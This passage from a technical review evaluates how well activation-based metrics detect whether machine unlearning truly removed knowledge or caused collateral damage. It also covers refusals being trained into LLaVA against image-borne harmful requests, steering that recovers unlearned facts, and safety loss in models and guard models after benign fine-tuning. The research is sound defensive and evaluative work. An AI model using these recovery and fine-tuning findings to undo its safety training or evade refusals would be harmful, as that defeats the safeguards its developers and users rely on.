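The rows of this table describe collateral damage and the columns describe removal. The boundaries are loose because the definitions have no numerical cutoffs. For example, a single request with plain gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's retain accuracy by 11.5 points even at the lowest learning rate, yet Xu and colleagues still class single requests as non-catastrophic.

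They found only tentative examples of the goal. One combined WAGLE, which updates only the weights with the most influence on forgetting, with gradient ascent and training on the retain set. After 50 requests, Yi-6B's accuracy was 27.8 percent on the forget set and 51.4 percent on the retain set. Relearning on unrelated text, which is a weak test of whether knowledge is gone, raised accuracy on the forget set only to 31.5 percent.

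Recovery also depends heavily on the relearning data. After gradient ascent at a learning rate of $6\times10^{-6}$, Yi-6B had a forget accuracy of 0 and a mean PCA distance of 31.7. Relearning on a tenth of the forget set restored accuracy to 67 percent, while the same amount of retain data restored almost nothing. Ten times as much retain data restored it to 76 percent, and that amount of unrelated text restored it to 66 percent. Jailbreak prompts, reworded questions, worked examples in the prompt and lower numerical precision all left accuracy at or near zero. Xu and colleagues limit their claim to a fixed kind and amount of relearning data, which is the most the distance could predict recovery for, since it was the same before every relearning run.

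### Does the distance predict recovery?

For gradient ascent on Yi-6B, PCA distance clearly separates recovery from failure. Across four random seeds, the 95 percent confidence interval for the mean PCA distance on the forget set ran from 60 to 206 at the highest learning rate, where the model failed to recover, and from about 1 to 21 at the lower two, where it recovered. But this comparison has only three learning rates, and the learning rate alone gives the same split. It did so too on Qwen3-8B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-3B, which all recovered after gradient ascent at $6\times10^{-6}$ but not at $5\times10^{-5}$.

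A fairer test holds the learning rate fixed and varies the method. Xu and colleagues ran four newer methods on the same task, including RMU, which pushes activations on the forget set toward random targets, and UnDIAL, which trains the model to imitate an adjusted version of its own outputs. AltPO trains the model to prefer alternative answers, and PDU treats unlearning as a problem with explicit limits on lost performance. These are the results at $3\times10^{-5}$:

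| Method | Mean PCA distance, forget set | Forget accuracy before relearning | Forget accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnDIAL | 24.7 | 7.9 | 61.3 |
| AltPO | 31.8 | 4.8 | 52.4 |
| RMU | 40.3 | 2.3 | 45.5 |
| PDU | 45.7 | 1.6 | 41.2 |

The distance correctly ranks the four methods by how much is recovered after relearning, and the learning rate cannot explain this. However, forget accuracy before relearning gives the same ranking, so the distance added nothing to an ordinary test score. Both measures also rank the methods correctly at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$. At $3\times10^{-6}$, forget accuracy still ranks all four correctly, but the distance swaps two of them. With four methods, a perfect ranking would occur by chance one time in 24.

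Distance has an advantage over accuracy when accuracy has already reached zero, because it can still distinguish between models. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.0 on the forget set after gradient ascent at learning rates of both $5\times10^{-6}$ and $6\times10^{-5}$. The distance was 2.6 at the lower rate and 33.9 at the higher one, and relearning restored accuracy to 77.2 percent and 0.2 percent, respectively. However, the learning rate also distinguished these two models.

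Comparing different methods at different rates exposes the distance's weakness. On the same Llama model, NPO at $6\times10^{-5}$ moved activations by only 1.3, but relearning brought forget accuracy to just 43.6 percent. Gradient ascent at $5\times10^{-6}$ moved them twice as far and the model recovered fully. Nor is there a threshold that works for every model. Yi-6B recovered from a distance of 31.7 and Qwen3-14B from 40.4, while Llama 3 8B Instruct failed to recover from 33.9. (Qwen3-14B had an easier task, because its forget accuracy had only fallen to 48 percent.)

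Failed relearning is also weaker evidence of removal than it seems, because relearning can itself damage a model. After six unlearning requests at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set had left Yi-6B almost intact, with a forget accuracy of 77.0 percent. Relearning on the forget set then lowered that accuracy to 61.6 percent and the model's score on grade-school math problems from 37.8 to 7.3 percent. A likely cause is that relearning used the same high learning rate as unlearning. Some of the failures at high rates may therefore reflect damage from relearning rather than lasting effects of unlearning.

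A model that has stopped working altogether is poor evidence that unlearning removed the knowledge. After 100 requests at the highest rate and a round of relearning, Yi-6B's accuracy was about 2 percent on both the forget set and the retain set. The knowledge may be gone, or the model may have lost the general abilities it needs to express it. Xu and colleagues' explanation, that large updates build up across many layers, would account for general damage as easily as for erasure.

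Comparing the distances on the forget and retain sets gives a better idea of how targeted an update was than either distance alone. At the highest rate, gradient ascent moved activations by 133 on the forget set and 121 on the retain set, so the change was hardly targeted. In the WAGLE example, the distances were 26.0 and 8.4. A higher ratio of forget to retain distance suggests a more selective update, but it does not establish that the target knowledge is gone.

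### Comparing the model with a retrained one

Distance from the base model is hard to interpret as a test of removal because nobody knows how far a correctly unlearned model should move. *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) therefore compares the unlearned model with a model retrained without the forget set. If unlearning worked, the two models should represent the forgotten records in about the same way.

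Let $h_u(x)$ and $h_r(x)$ be the activations of the unlearned and retrained models for record $x$, taken just before the output layer. Their main measure, $M_2$, compares how well the two models agree on the forget set $F$ and the retain set $R$:

$$M_2 = \operatorname*{mean}_{x\in F}\,\cos\big(h_u(x),h_r(x)\big) - \operatorname*{median}_{x\in R}\,\cos\big(h_u(x),h_r(x)\big).$$

A value of 0 means that the models agree equally well on both sets. Cosma and Finke interpret a negative value as a trace of the forgotten records. Subtracting the retain set's similarity is meant to cancel any drift that affects all records alike, so $M_2$ tests for failed removal rather than collateral damage.

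The experiments used small networks trained on ten tabular datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease and credit risk, with ten random seeds each. The forget set was 1, 5 or 10 percent of the training records. Four unlearning methods passed the usual output tests on average. A membership inference test had an average accuracy between 0.486 and 0.539, where guessing would score 0.5, and accuracy on retained and new records was largely preserved. But $M_2$ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and forget-set size, and significantly so in 10 of them.

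The effects were tiny, between $-0.0008$ and $-0.0047$, and most of them depend on an odd feature of the formula, which subtracts a median from a mean. These differ whenever a few records have unusually low similarity. If the forget set and the retain set each contained five records with similarities of 0.999, 0.999, 0.999, 0.999 and 0.989, the mean would be 0.997 and the median 0.999. $M_2$ would then be $-0.002$, as large as many of the reported effects, even though the two sets are identical.

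When Cosma and Finke replaced the retain set's median with its mean, 5 of the 12 results changed sign, and only 3 were significant on a simpler test, compared with all 12 when they used the median. They defend the median by arguing that a tail of poorly matched retain records would otherwise hide the signal. They also checked that $M_2$ averages about zero for pairs of retrained models, but those models started from different random seeds and had an average similarity of only 0.43, compared with 0.99 for original and retrained models that shared a seed. The check therefore doesn't show what $M_2$ would be for two correctly trained models as similar as the ones in the main experiment.

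$M_2$ also depends on the batch size used in training. The main experiment used every training record in each update. With small batches, which are standard, $M_2$ became positive for three of the four methods. Cosma and Finke attribute this to the order of the batches, which creates further differences between the models. The three results that hold with the mean as well as the median are some evidence that output tests missed incomplete removal, but the claim of 10 in 12 is much too strong.

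A simpler measurement compares the model's representations of the forget set with the retrained model's, before and after unlearning. This avoids the choice between median and mean. On average, the similarity fell after unlearning, even though the original model had trained on the forgotten records. So the methods did not move activations toward those of the retrained model, their supposed target. This need not mean that the records left a trace, since general drift away from the original model would have the same effect.

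### Finding traces without retraining

Cosma and Finke also propose a measure, $M_4$, that needs only the unlearned model. For each forgotten record, they compute the cosine similarity to the most similar retained record. They do the same for each retained record, comparing it with the other retained records. $M_4$ is the share of retained records whose similarity is no higher than the forgotten record's, averaged over the forgotten records. Its expected value is 0.5 if forgotten records blend in with the rest.

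On the tabular data, $M_4$ averaged between 0.506 and 0.538 and did not differ significantly from 0.5. The retrained models had similar values within each dataset, so the deviations seem to come from the data rather than from information the unlearned models retained.

The results were more striking for photographs of faces, where Cosma and Finke trained a network to classify gender and then had it unlearn all the pictures of certain people. When the forget set was 1 percent of the data, $M_4$ was 0.94 before unlearning, 0.91 after gradient ascent and 0.87 after further training on the retain set. SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to give different outputs from the original on the forget set, overshot 0.5 and reached 0.24. Cosma and Finke conclude that the network had memorized identities and that no method removed them cleanly. That is plausible, but they give no value for a network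 retrained without those faces, and the tabular results show that $M_4$ can differ from 0.5 even for a retrained model.

In other image experiments, unlearning caused large internal changes even though there was little sign of anything to remove. The original ResNet-18 networks had values of about 0.5 on three sets of everyday images. After NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, the values were between 0.03 and 0.16. The method pushed the forgotten images far from all the others. A correctly retrained network would probably treat those images much like any others, so someone using a simple displacement measure might mistake this shift for thorough removal.

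### New refusals with little internal change

A model's behavior can also change a lot while its activations change little. Balaji and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts text and images, to stop answering harmful written requests. They then showed it pictures containing harmful requests as text. The attack success rate fell from 86 to 1 percent, but CKA between the original and trained models on harmful images was still 0.95.

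The score of 86 percent counts every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. A safety classifier labeled 34 percent of the original model's answers unsafe, and 0.4 percent after unlearning. The fall in harmful answers is therefore smaller than the fall in the headline numbers, though still large. Balaji and colleagues computed CKA on only 100 inputs per category, but used the debiased version.

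They attribute the result to a change in the decision the model makes near its output, which carries over from text to images without much change in how the model represents the images. This fits the theory that a small shift in the right direction can change an answer. In their other five combinations of model and training data, however, lower CKA on the untrained kind of input went with a larger drop in attack success.

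The unlearning was shallow. On 90 new pictures that presented harmful requests in other styles, such as recipes or course material, LLaVA gave no refusal phrase in 69 percent of its answers, and the classifier judged 16 percent of its answers unsafe. The true rate of harmful answers probably lies between these figures, because phrase matching counts gibberish as harmful, while the classifier missed about three quarters of the answers from unlearned models that human raters judged unsafe.

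CKA was not good evidence of whether the knowledge had survived. InstructBLIP, whose CKA fell furthest, was also vulnerable to the new pictures. It failed to use a refusal phrase 58 percent of the time, and the classifier judged 19 percent of its answers unsafe.

The experiment is even less informative about collateral damage. After the text training, LLaVA's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 10.5 to 8.5 percent. Accuracy started so low that it had little room to fall, so this test could miss serious damage.

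### Facts that survive in another language

A model can seem to know a fact when asked in one language but not in another. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B facts about 200 invented authors, then used preference training to make the models answer "I don't know" to questions about 1 percent of them. They repeated this in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and used a separate language model to judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

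After Qwen learned the facts in English, it scored 93 on English questions about the target authors. Unlearning in English lowered that score by 90 points, but unlearning in German lowered it by only 17, to 76. Qwen had already answered German questions poorly before unlearning, scoring only 11. A tester who asked only in German afterwards would have seen a score of about 7 and might have wrongly concluded that unlearning had worked. Unlearning transferred more strongly between languages in some other cases. For example, when Qwen had learned the facts in Turkish, unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points.

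Xiang and colleagues compared activations before and after unlearning and found that the early and middle layers still shared representations across languages, while most of the change was in later layers. They take this as a sign that unlearning suppressed the facts without erasing them. The pattern alone is weak evidence for this, because Billa found that ordinary fine-tuning also usually changes later layers most.

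To test the idea directly, they extracted a single direction from the difference between the models' activations before and after unlearning, and used it to steer the unlearned model as it generated answers. This recovered about 50 percent of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in Gemma, without relearning or using the forgotten data. One direction cannot contain the answers to dozens of unrelated questions, so the facts must still have been in the weights.

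The steering result is among the best evidence that an internal comparison can reveal when unlearning has failed to remove knowledge. It depended on the direction of the activation shift, which a distance does not measure. Two updates could move activations equally far, one by adding a general tendency to say "I don't know" and the other by scrambling the facts, and only the first would be so easy to reverse. The experiment shows that the knowledge remained, but most outsiders could not use this method to extract it, because computing the direction requires the model from before unlearning.

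### Which changes were necessary?

If a developer can reverse part of an internal change while the target knowledge stays suppressed, unlearning did not need that part. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, call this recoverable drift. They measure internal change as a percentage of the original activations' size, within a set of directions that matter for text the model should still handle well. If $P$ projects an activation onto those directions, the measure is

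$$D_I = 100\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\|P\,\delta(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_x\|P\,h_0(x)\|^2}},$$

where $\delta(x)$ is the activation shift and $h_0(x)$ the base model's activation. The inputs are unrelated to the target knowledge, so this is a measure of collateral change.

One study saved copies of models at several points during unlearning with different methods, then trained each copy back toward the base model while trying to keep the target knowledge suppressed. Internal displacement generally fell, and forgetting hardly changed. General ability also improved, but by different amounts depending on the unlearning method.

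They built this repair into a two-stage unlearning method. The first stage edits weights in the middle layers to weaken the model's association between a question and the target answer. The second trains the model to match the base model's output probabilities on unrelated text, and rejects any update that strengthens the target answers beyond a fixed limit. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Random guessing would give a score of 25 percent on both.

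| Version of the model | WMDP accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.0 | 68.4 |
| After the edits | 29.2 | 57.9 |
| After the edits and the repair | 29.0 | 63.8 |
| After a repair without the limit on target answers | 44.6 | 64.8 |

The repair restored more than half of the lost general knowledge without raising accuracy on hazardous questions, so much of the collateral damage was avoidable. But without the limit, training on unrelated text alone brought back about half of the lost hazardous knowledge. Moving a model closer to its base can both repair damage and undo unlearning, and a smaller overall distance would not distinguish the two.

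The limit also made the knowledge harder to recover, though a short round of training on harmless data still brought some of it back. After 32 steps, the repaired model kept 70 percent of its forgetting, compared with 48 percent for the version without the limit.

This study supports the idea that some internal change is unnecessary, but it gives only indirect evidence that internal distance predicts how much lost ability a model can regain. The repair minimizes output KL, and the researchers use internal displacement as a diagnostic. They do not report whether models with a larger displacement had more lost ability to regain, which a developer would want to know before deciding whether to run a repair.

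### Testing the metrics themselves

Dorna and colleagues, who built OpenUnlearning, asked whether the metrics that researchers use to judge removal are trustworthy. They tested each metric for faithfulness, meaning that it separates models that have the target knowledge from models that lack it. They trained one group of models on the target facts and another without them, then calculated the AUROC for how well each metric told the two groups apart. They knew which models had been trained on the facts, so they could check the metrics against a known right answer, which an ordinary unlearning experiment lacks.

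The study also tested how robust the metrics were by retraining the unlearned model on some of the forgotten data or storing its weights at lower precision. If a metric indicates that knowledge is gone but a slight change to the model brings it back, the metric probably missed knowledge that was still there. Extraction strength, which measures how much of the start of an answer a model needs before it can complete the rest word for word, did best overall.

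They compared only output-based metrics, so the results don't show whether activation distances would do better or worse. The same procedure would work for mean PCA distance or $M_4$, and it would avoid the main problem with Xu and colleagues' comparison, where nobody knows which models still contain the knowledge. It would still need a separate check for collateral damage, because a model that answers every question with gibberish has an extraction strength near zero, just like a model that never learned the facts.

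## Locating the damage: nearby inputs and changed features

Even when activations are a poor measure of how much ability a model lost in an update, they can show where to look for the loss. If a model has unlearned one topic, it makes sense to check for damage on the inputs it represents most similarly to that topic. A more ambitious approach compares the internal features of the original and updated models to try to identify, before anyone chooses a test, which subjects changed.

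### Why damage spreads to similar inputs

Dolgova and Stich, whose digit classifier lost the most accuracy on the digits it represented most like the unlearned 9s, measure damage against a model retrained without the deleted data. For a group of inputs $B$, the loss is

$$\Delta(B) = \text{accuracy}_{\text{retrained}}(B) - \text{accuracy}_{\text{unlearned}}(B).$$

They explain the pattern with a proof for linear regression, where the prediction for an input $x$ is $x\cdot\theta$. Suppose a developer wants to unlearn one example with input $x_f$ and target $y_f$. Gradient ascent pushes its prediction away from the target:

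$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 2\eta\,(x_f\cdot\theta_t - y_f)\,x_f,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The argument goes as follows:

1. Each update moves the weights along $x_f$ and in no other direction.
2. The error on the deleted example grows by the same factor, $g = 1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2$, at every update.
3. The prediction for another input $x_q$ changes in proportion to $x_q\cdot x_f$, so an input at right angles to $x_f$ is unaffected.
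4. With many training examples, retraining without one of them would hardly change the model, so nearly all the extra error comes from gradient ascent.

Averaged over random noise in the targets, with variance $\sigma^2$, the extra squared error on a retained example is about

$$(x_q\cdot x_f)^2\,c\,\sigma^2, \qquad c = \frac{(g^T-1)^2}{\|x_f\|^4},$$

where $g$ is the growth factor from step 2 and $T$ is the number of updates. Take inputs of length 1, a learning rate of 0.05 and ten updates, which gives $c = 2.54$. An input with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the deleted one gains an error of $1.63\sigma^2$. At a similarity of 0.2 the gain is only $0.10\sigma^2$, or 16 times less.

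Because the formula squares the similarity, the damage is as large for an input pointing in the opposite direction as for one pointing the same way. "Near" therefore means aligned, much as in the spillover theorem. The proof also treats the inputs as fixed. It would apply to a neural network's output layer if the activations feeding that layer stayed the same, but unlearning usually changes those too.

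Dolgova and Stich prove a similar result for logistic regression trained on random labels. Apart from a general shrinking of the weights, the damage to a retained example depends on the part of its input that lies in the span of the forgotten inputs. Adding ordinary training on the retain set can eventually restore the retrained model's outputs on every retained example, but not on new inputs that share directions with the forgotten ones. A developer who checks only the retained training data could therefore find nothing wrong while the model still mishandles such inputs from users.

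### Damage that averages hide

The main experiments used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Dolgova and Stich deleted half of the training pictures of couches and tried several unlearning methods. One was influence unlearning, which estimates how the deleted pictures affected the weights and reverses that effect. These are some of the resulting accuracies, in percent:

| Model | All retained pictures | Retained couches | New couches |
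|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the deleted couches | 99.9 | 99.7 | 49.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 50.2 |

Influence unlearning looked almost perfect on the full retain set, but it lowered the score on the remaining couches by 25 points. This barely changed the average because those couches make up only about 0.5 percent of the retained pictures. When the researchers deleted 90 percent of the couches instead, influence unlearning scored 97.8 percent on all retained pictures but 17.6 percent on the retained couches, compared with 98.8 percent for the retrained model. Unlearning with random labels spread the damage more widely, and the resulting model did about as well as the retrained one on new couches.

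The researchers also grouped pictures by the cosine similarity between their activations and the average activation of the deleted couch pictures. Losses were largest in the most similar groups, for both retained and new pictures. About 1,000 retained pictures had a similarity above roughly 0.75, and at most about 250 of those were couches, so high similarity does not just reflect a shared label. Still, it was predictable that unlearning couches would harm performance on other couch pictures. A harder test would be whether activations locate the damage better than a list of the classes that the original model tends to confuse with couches.

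A developer can find which inputs are vulnerable with little compute and without a retrained model. The developer copies the original model, takes one step of gradient ascent on the forget set, and measures how much accuracy falls in each similarity group. This combines the two kinds of measure, using activations to sort the inputs and accuracy to measure the harm.

Dolgova and Stich used the result to repair their unlearning method. They trained a small network on the 1,000 retained pictures most similar to the deleted ones, then used its predictions for the deleted pictures in place of random labels. The unlearned model scored 97.4 percent on retained couches and 43.0 percent on new ones. On the deleted couches it scored 53 percent, compared with the retrained model's 47 percent. When they trained the small network on 1,000 randomly chosen pictures instead, the score on the deleted couches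 was only 20 percent. But a random 1,000 would include only about five couches, so this comparison mostly shows that the small network needs couches in its training data. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) also uses similarity between activations to protect retained images, by choosing which weights to change.

### Neighboring facts in language models

There is less evidence for language models. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) tested unlearning on facts from Wikidata, an online database that links people, places and things. For example, a model that had to forget which prize Einstein won should still know where he was born. They included only retained facts whose answers were more than three links from the forgotten answer, so that the model could not use one to work out the other.

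They then compared each retained question's activations with those of the forgotten questions. For the least similar quarter of the retained questions, the average cosine similarity was 0.48, and the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.85 after unlearning. For the most similar quarter, the figures were 0.61 and 0.75. This gap of 10 percentage points is consistent with damage concentrating near the forgotten questions.

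However, these are probabilities after unlearning, not drops in probability, and the similar facts may have been harder for the model from the start. It is also unclear which of the paper's two models the probabilities come from. In the paper's detailed results for Llama 3 8B, retained facts had an average probability of at least 0.85 after every unlearning method. If the quartiles come from that model, the middle two must have averaged about 0.90 or more, so probability would not fall steadily as similarity rises.

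Dahal and colleagues support the result with a proof that an input close enough to the forgotten one must also move when the weights change. The proof puts no upper limit on how far distant inputs move, though, and movement need not cause harm. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) found that damage spread little when language models unlearned a single example. In all but one case, performance on similar examples fell but stayed above its level before the model had learned them. In the exception, the model lost its basic ability to answer similar questions. Similarity is a sensible way to choose what to test first, but it does not reliably predict damage.

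### Comparing two models feature by feature

Similarity to a forget set doesn't help locate damage if the developer has no forget set or the damage affects an unrelated subject. Model diffing looks for changes directly by comparing the internals of the original and changed models. One tool for this is the crosscoder, which expresses activations as sums of a few feature directions from a very long list. Features are meant to be easier to interpret than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated concepts.

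A crosscoder uses one list for both models. Its encoder takes the activations $h_0$ and $h_1$ that the two models produce for the same token and calculates a strength $z_j$ for each feature, setting nearly all of them to zero. Two decoders then rebuild the activations:

$$h_0 \approx \sum_j z_j\,d_j^{(0)}, \qquad h_1 \approx \sum_j z_j\,d_j^{(1)}.$$

Training minimizes the squared error of both reconstructions. The strengths are the same for both models, so any difference between the models has to appear in the directions $d_j$. If feature 500 has a direction of length 1 in the base model and 0.1 in the updated model, the update has probably suppressed whatever that feature represents.

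MNEME, the method in *Reviving Your MNEME*, turns this into a prediction of side effects:

1. Run about 200 million tokens of general text or chat logs through both models, and train a crosscoder with roughly 100,000 features on layer 14.
2. Score how much each feature grew or shrank, either from the lengths of its two directions or from how much of the feature each model's activations need for an accurate reconstruction.
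3. Have a language model with 70 billion parameters read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and describe what they have in common, then shorten the description to a label such as "chemistry" or "law".
4. Match the labels to the subjects in a benchmark, and compare them with the subjects in which the updated model's scores fell.

The researchers look at the benchmark's list of subjects only in the last step, so that it cannot influence the labels.

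### How well MNEME finds the damage

One test used models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge about biology. The side effects were sometimes severe. For example, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on professional medicine fell from 74.6 to 25.7 percent, about the same as guessing among four answers. *Reviving Your MNEME* reports predicting the affected subjects with 96 percent accuracy in a smaller Llama model and 92 percent in Llama 3 8B. When GPT-4o predicted them from a description of the update, it scored between 41 and 47 percent across the three models tested.

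These scores are less impressive than they sound because the paper defines accuracy as the share of declining subjects that MNEME flagged, which most researchers would call recall. A method that flagged every subject would score 100 percent. The paper doesn't report precision, the share of flagged subjects that had really declined, for this test.

The paper does report precision for a model fine-tuned to write insecure code. This fine-tuning also made the model malicious in unrelated conversations. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, MNEME had 92.2 percent accuracy, 91.5 percent precision and 63.0 percent recall. So the model had usually become worse at the subjects MNEME flagged, but MNEME missed more than a third of the declines.

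Even this reading is uncertain. By the paper's formula, accuracy and recall should be equal. They are equal for random guessing (50.0 percent) and for GPT-4o's guesses (46.2 percent), but not for MNEME. It is safer to rely on the lower figure. Several of the headline figures also differ from the detailed results:

| Test | Abstract or introduction | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning hazardous knowledge | up to 95% | up to 98% in the text, 96% in the chart |
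| Harmful features after insecure-code training | 50% | 68.2% |
| Harmful features after ordinary instruction training | 85% | 92.9% |

For Zephyr-7B, another of the unlearned models, the text gives 98 percent and the chart 88 percent.

Some of the declines MNEME had to predict may be noise. Llama 3 8B's score on college chemistry fell from 45 to 39 percent after unlearning. MMLU has only 100 questions on that subject, so the drop amounts to six answers and could easily be due to chance. A method that predicted no decline there would lose points even if the drop was noise.

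The choice of baselines is a bigger weakness. The paper compares MNEME with random guessing, GPT-4o's guesses and a perfect predictor, but not with a displacement measure, CKA or output KL. In the test on ordinary instruction training, GPT-4o's guesses scored 94.1 percent, slightly better than MNEME, without using either model's activations.

A simple alternative is to sort the same general text by subject, calculate the mean L2 shift and output KL for each subject, and flag the subjects with the largest values. If this found the declining subjects as well as a crosscoder does, there would be little reason to train one. The two approaches could give different results, since Blackwell found that crosscoder change did not track output KL across four fine-tuned 70B models.

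### What the average shift reveals about training

The average activation shift sometimes reveals a lot about an update. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking, giving risky financial advice or hiding a secret word in a guessing game. They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each model and its base, and averaged the shift in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens. The centroid shift is the length of such an average, but they used its direction instead.

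To interpret the direction, the researchers inserted it into the model's activations on a prompt about repeating words and recorded which words the model predicted next. For a model trained on baking documents, "culinary" was among the most likely. They also added the direction to the model's activations while it wrote, which made the text resemble the fine-tuning data. With the direction added, the baking model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something like a recipe.

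An agent based on GPT-5 then used these results to guess what each model had learned. With five additional questions to the models, it identified the broad subject or purpose in 91 percent of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39 percent, even with 50 questions. Specific details were harder to identify. The agent with access to the activation differences scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30 percent of the models, compared with 1 percent for the chat-only agent.

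Knowing the subject of the training is useful to an outside auditor, but the developer already knows it and wants to know which other abilities suffered. An experiment by Minder and colleagues comes closer to answering that. They took three models trained on false facts and replaced the component of their activations along the average shift with the base model's. Predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three. Predictions of unrelated text improved in two, so the shift had been doing some harm there. The result for the third was unclear, because replacing activations along other directions was about as disruptive. Intervening on activations gives better evidence than a correlation would that an internal change caused collateral damage, although this test measured only next-word prediction.

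These traces may be unusually strong because the training was narrow. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened them considerably. When the two were mixed in equal numbers, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Finding no readable trace is therefore weak evidence that an update changed nothing else.

### Old features in new places

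A search for features that appeared or disappeared could miss a common change, in which the updated model uses an existing feature on different inputs. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with their chat versions. For each base model, they trained a sparse autoencoder, which works like a crosscoder for a single model. They tested whether the autoencoder's features could also reconstruct the chat model's activations.

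The base model's features transferred well to the chat model. Reconstruction was about 7 to 8 percent worse on the chat model and chat data than on the base model and ordinary text. Most of that came from the change of data, and only 2 to 3 percent from the change of model. Autoencoders trained directly on the chat models did about 9 percent better, so the base model's features didn't capture some of the change.

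One could suspect that the features transferred simply because the activations had barely moved. Galichin and colleagues therefore looked at the tokens for which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13 to 17 percent of the total. They measured how many active features the models shared:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{features active in both models}}{\text{features active in either model}}.$$

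The overlap was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model has 100 active features and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. Yet the chat activation was closer to its reconstruction from the base model's features than to the base activation. The chat models seemed to use many of the same features, but in different places. The overlap measure exaggerates the change somewhat, because replacing a barely active feature counts as much as replacing a strong one.

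*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* used crosscoders to study training on worked-out reasoning. This training improved reasoning but severely harmed general performance. It both repurposed features that the base and finetuned models shared and suppressed others that only the base model had. To locate damage, a developer therefore needs to know whether a feature still exists and which inputs activate it before and after the update.

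### The cost compared with a benchmark

Testing both models on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions would take about 4 million tokens, at roughly 150 tokens per question. MNEME runs 200 million tokens through each model, about 100 times as many in total. It then requires training the crosscoder, which has about 2 billion weights for a layer with 4,096 neurons, and paying for a much larger model to describe the features. An earlier version of *Reviving Your MNEME* called the method "lightweight", but the published abstract does not use the word.

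For any subject that a benchmark covers, running the benchmark takes less compute than MNEME and measures the damage directly. The reason to use MNEME is that it could find damage in subjects nobody thought to test. That is plausible, but the evidence on lost knowledge comes entirely from subjects that existing benchmarks cover. Training a sparse autoencoder also takes a lot of compute (Galichin and colleagues used 2 billion tokens for each), though a developer can reuse it for every later update of the same base model.

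The average-shift method takes far less compute. It processes only the first five tokens of 10,000 texts, or 50,000 tokens per model, and then runs an agent to interpret the result. Sorting questions by their similarity to the forget set takes even less when a developer is already running a benchmark, because the base model computes the necessary activations as it reads the questions. The developer can then report accuracy separately for the most similar questions.

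## Safety loss after harmless fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training models on ordinary instruction data can make them less likely to refuse harmful requests, and the problem is still common. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four recent models on math, programming, general instructions, medicine or law. Of the 16 resulting models, 15 refused fewer harmful requests than before. The training subject did not reliably predict the size of the drop. Training on programming lowered the average refusal rate by 64.5 percentage points in a Llama model with 3.2 billion parameters, but by 0.3 points in a Qwen model with 4 billion.

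An internal measure could warn developers of such losses before they run a long series of safety tests. Total activation shift is a weak candidate, because in the Safety Anchor experiments harmful answers rose sharply while the shift stayed nearly constant. Researchers have therefore tried to measure only the part of the shift that involves safety.

### A safety subspace in three guard models

Guard models screen requests before they reach a chatbot or agent. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three of them (Granite Guardian, LlamaGuard and WildGuard) on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. They then measured how far the models' activations had moved within a "safety subspace", a small set of directions meant to separate harmful prompts from benign ones.

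To find this subspace, they ran 40 harmful and 40 benign prompts through the original model and subtracted each group's average activation from the activations in that group. They added 32 copies of the difference between the two averages, each multiplied by 5, to the resulting 80 rows. They then kept the 32 directions along which the combined rows varied most. Safety drift is the average of $\|U\delta(x)\|$ over the prompts, where the rows of $U$ are those directions.

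The name "safety drift" is somewhat misleading, because the measure is close to a general measure of displacement. Only the added copies contain the difference between harmful and benign prompts. Subtracting the averages removes that difference from the other 80 rows, which contain variation within each group, such as differences in topic. The subspace therefore has roughly one direction that separates the groups and 31 that mostly do not.

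Hossain and colleagues compared safety drift with CKA and with the Fisher score, which divides the distance between the two groups' averages by the sum of their spreads:

$$\text{Fisher score} = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{benign}}\|}{\sigma_{\text{harmful}}+\sigma_{\text{benign}}}.$$

These are the results at the last layer they measured. Arrows show the change from the original model to the fine-tuned one.

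| Model | Refusal rate | Safety drift | CKA with the original | Fisher score | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% → 0% | 48.6 | 0.00 | 0.68 → 0.00 | 12.2 → 0.0 |
| LlamaGuard | 5% → 15% | 46.0 | 0.83 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 12.3 → 10.0 |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 17.2 | 0.83 | 0.97 → 1.01 | 11.0 → 7.9 |

They conclude that CKA and class separation predict safety more reliably than displacement does.

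### Does structure predict refusals better?

The table gives little support for that conclusion. LlamaGuard and WildGuard have the same CKA, yet after fine-tuning LlamaGuard refused more often and WildGuard refused much less often. The Fisher score moved in the wrong direction in both models, falling in LlamaGuard and rising in WildGuard. Safety drift was no more informative, since it was nearly the same in LlamaGuard and Granite Guardian.

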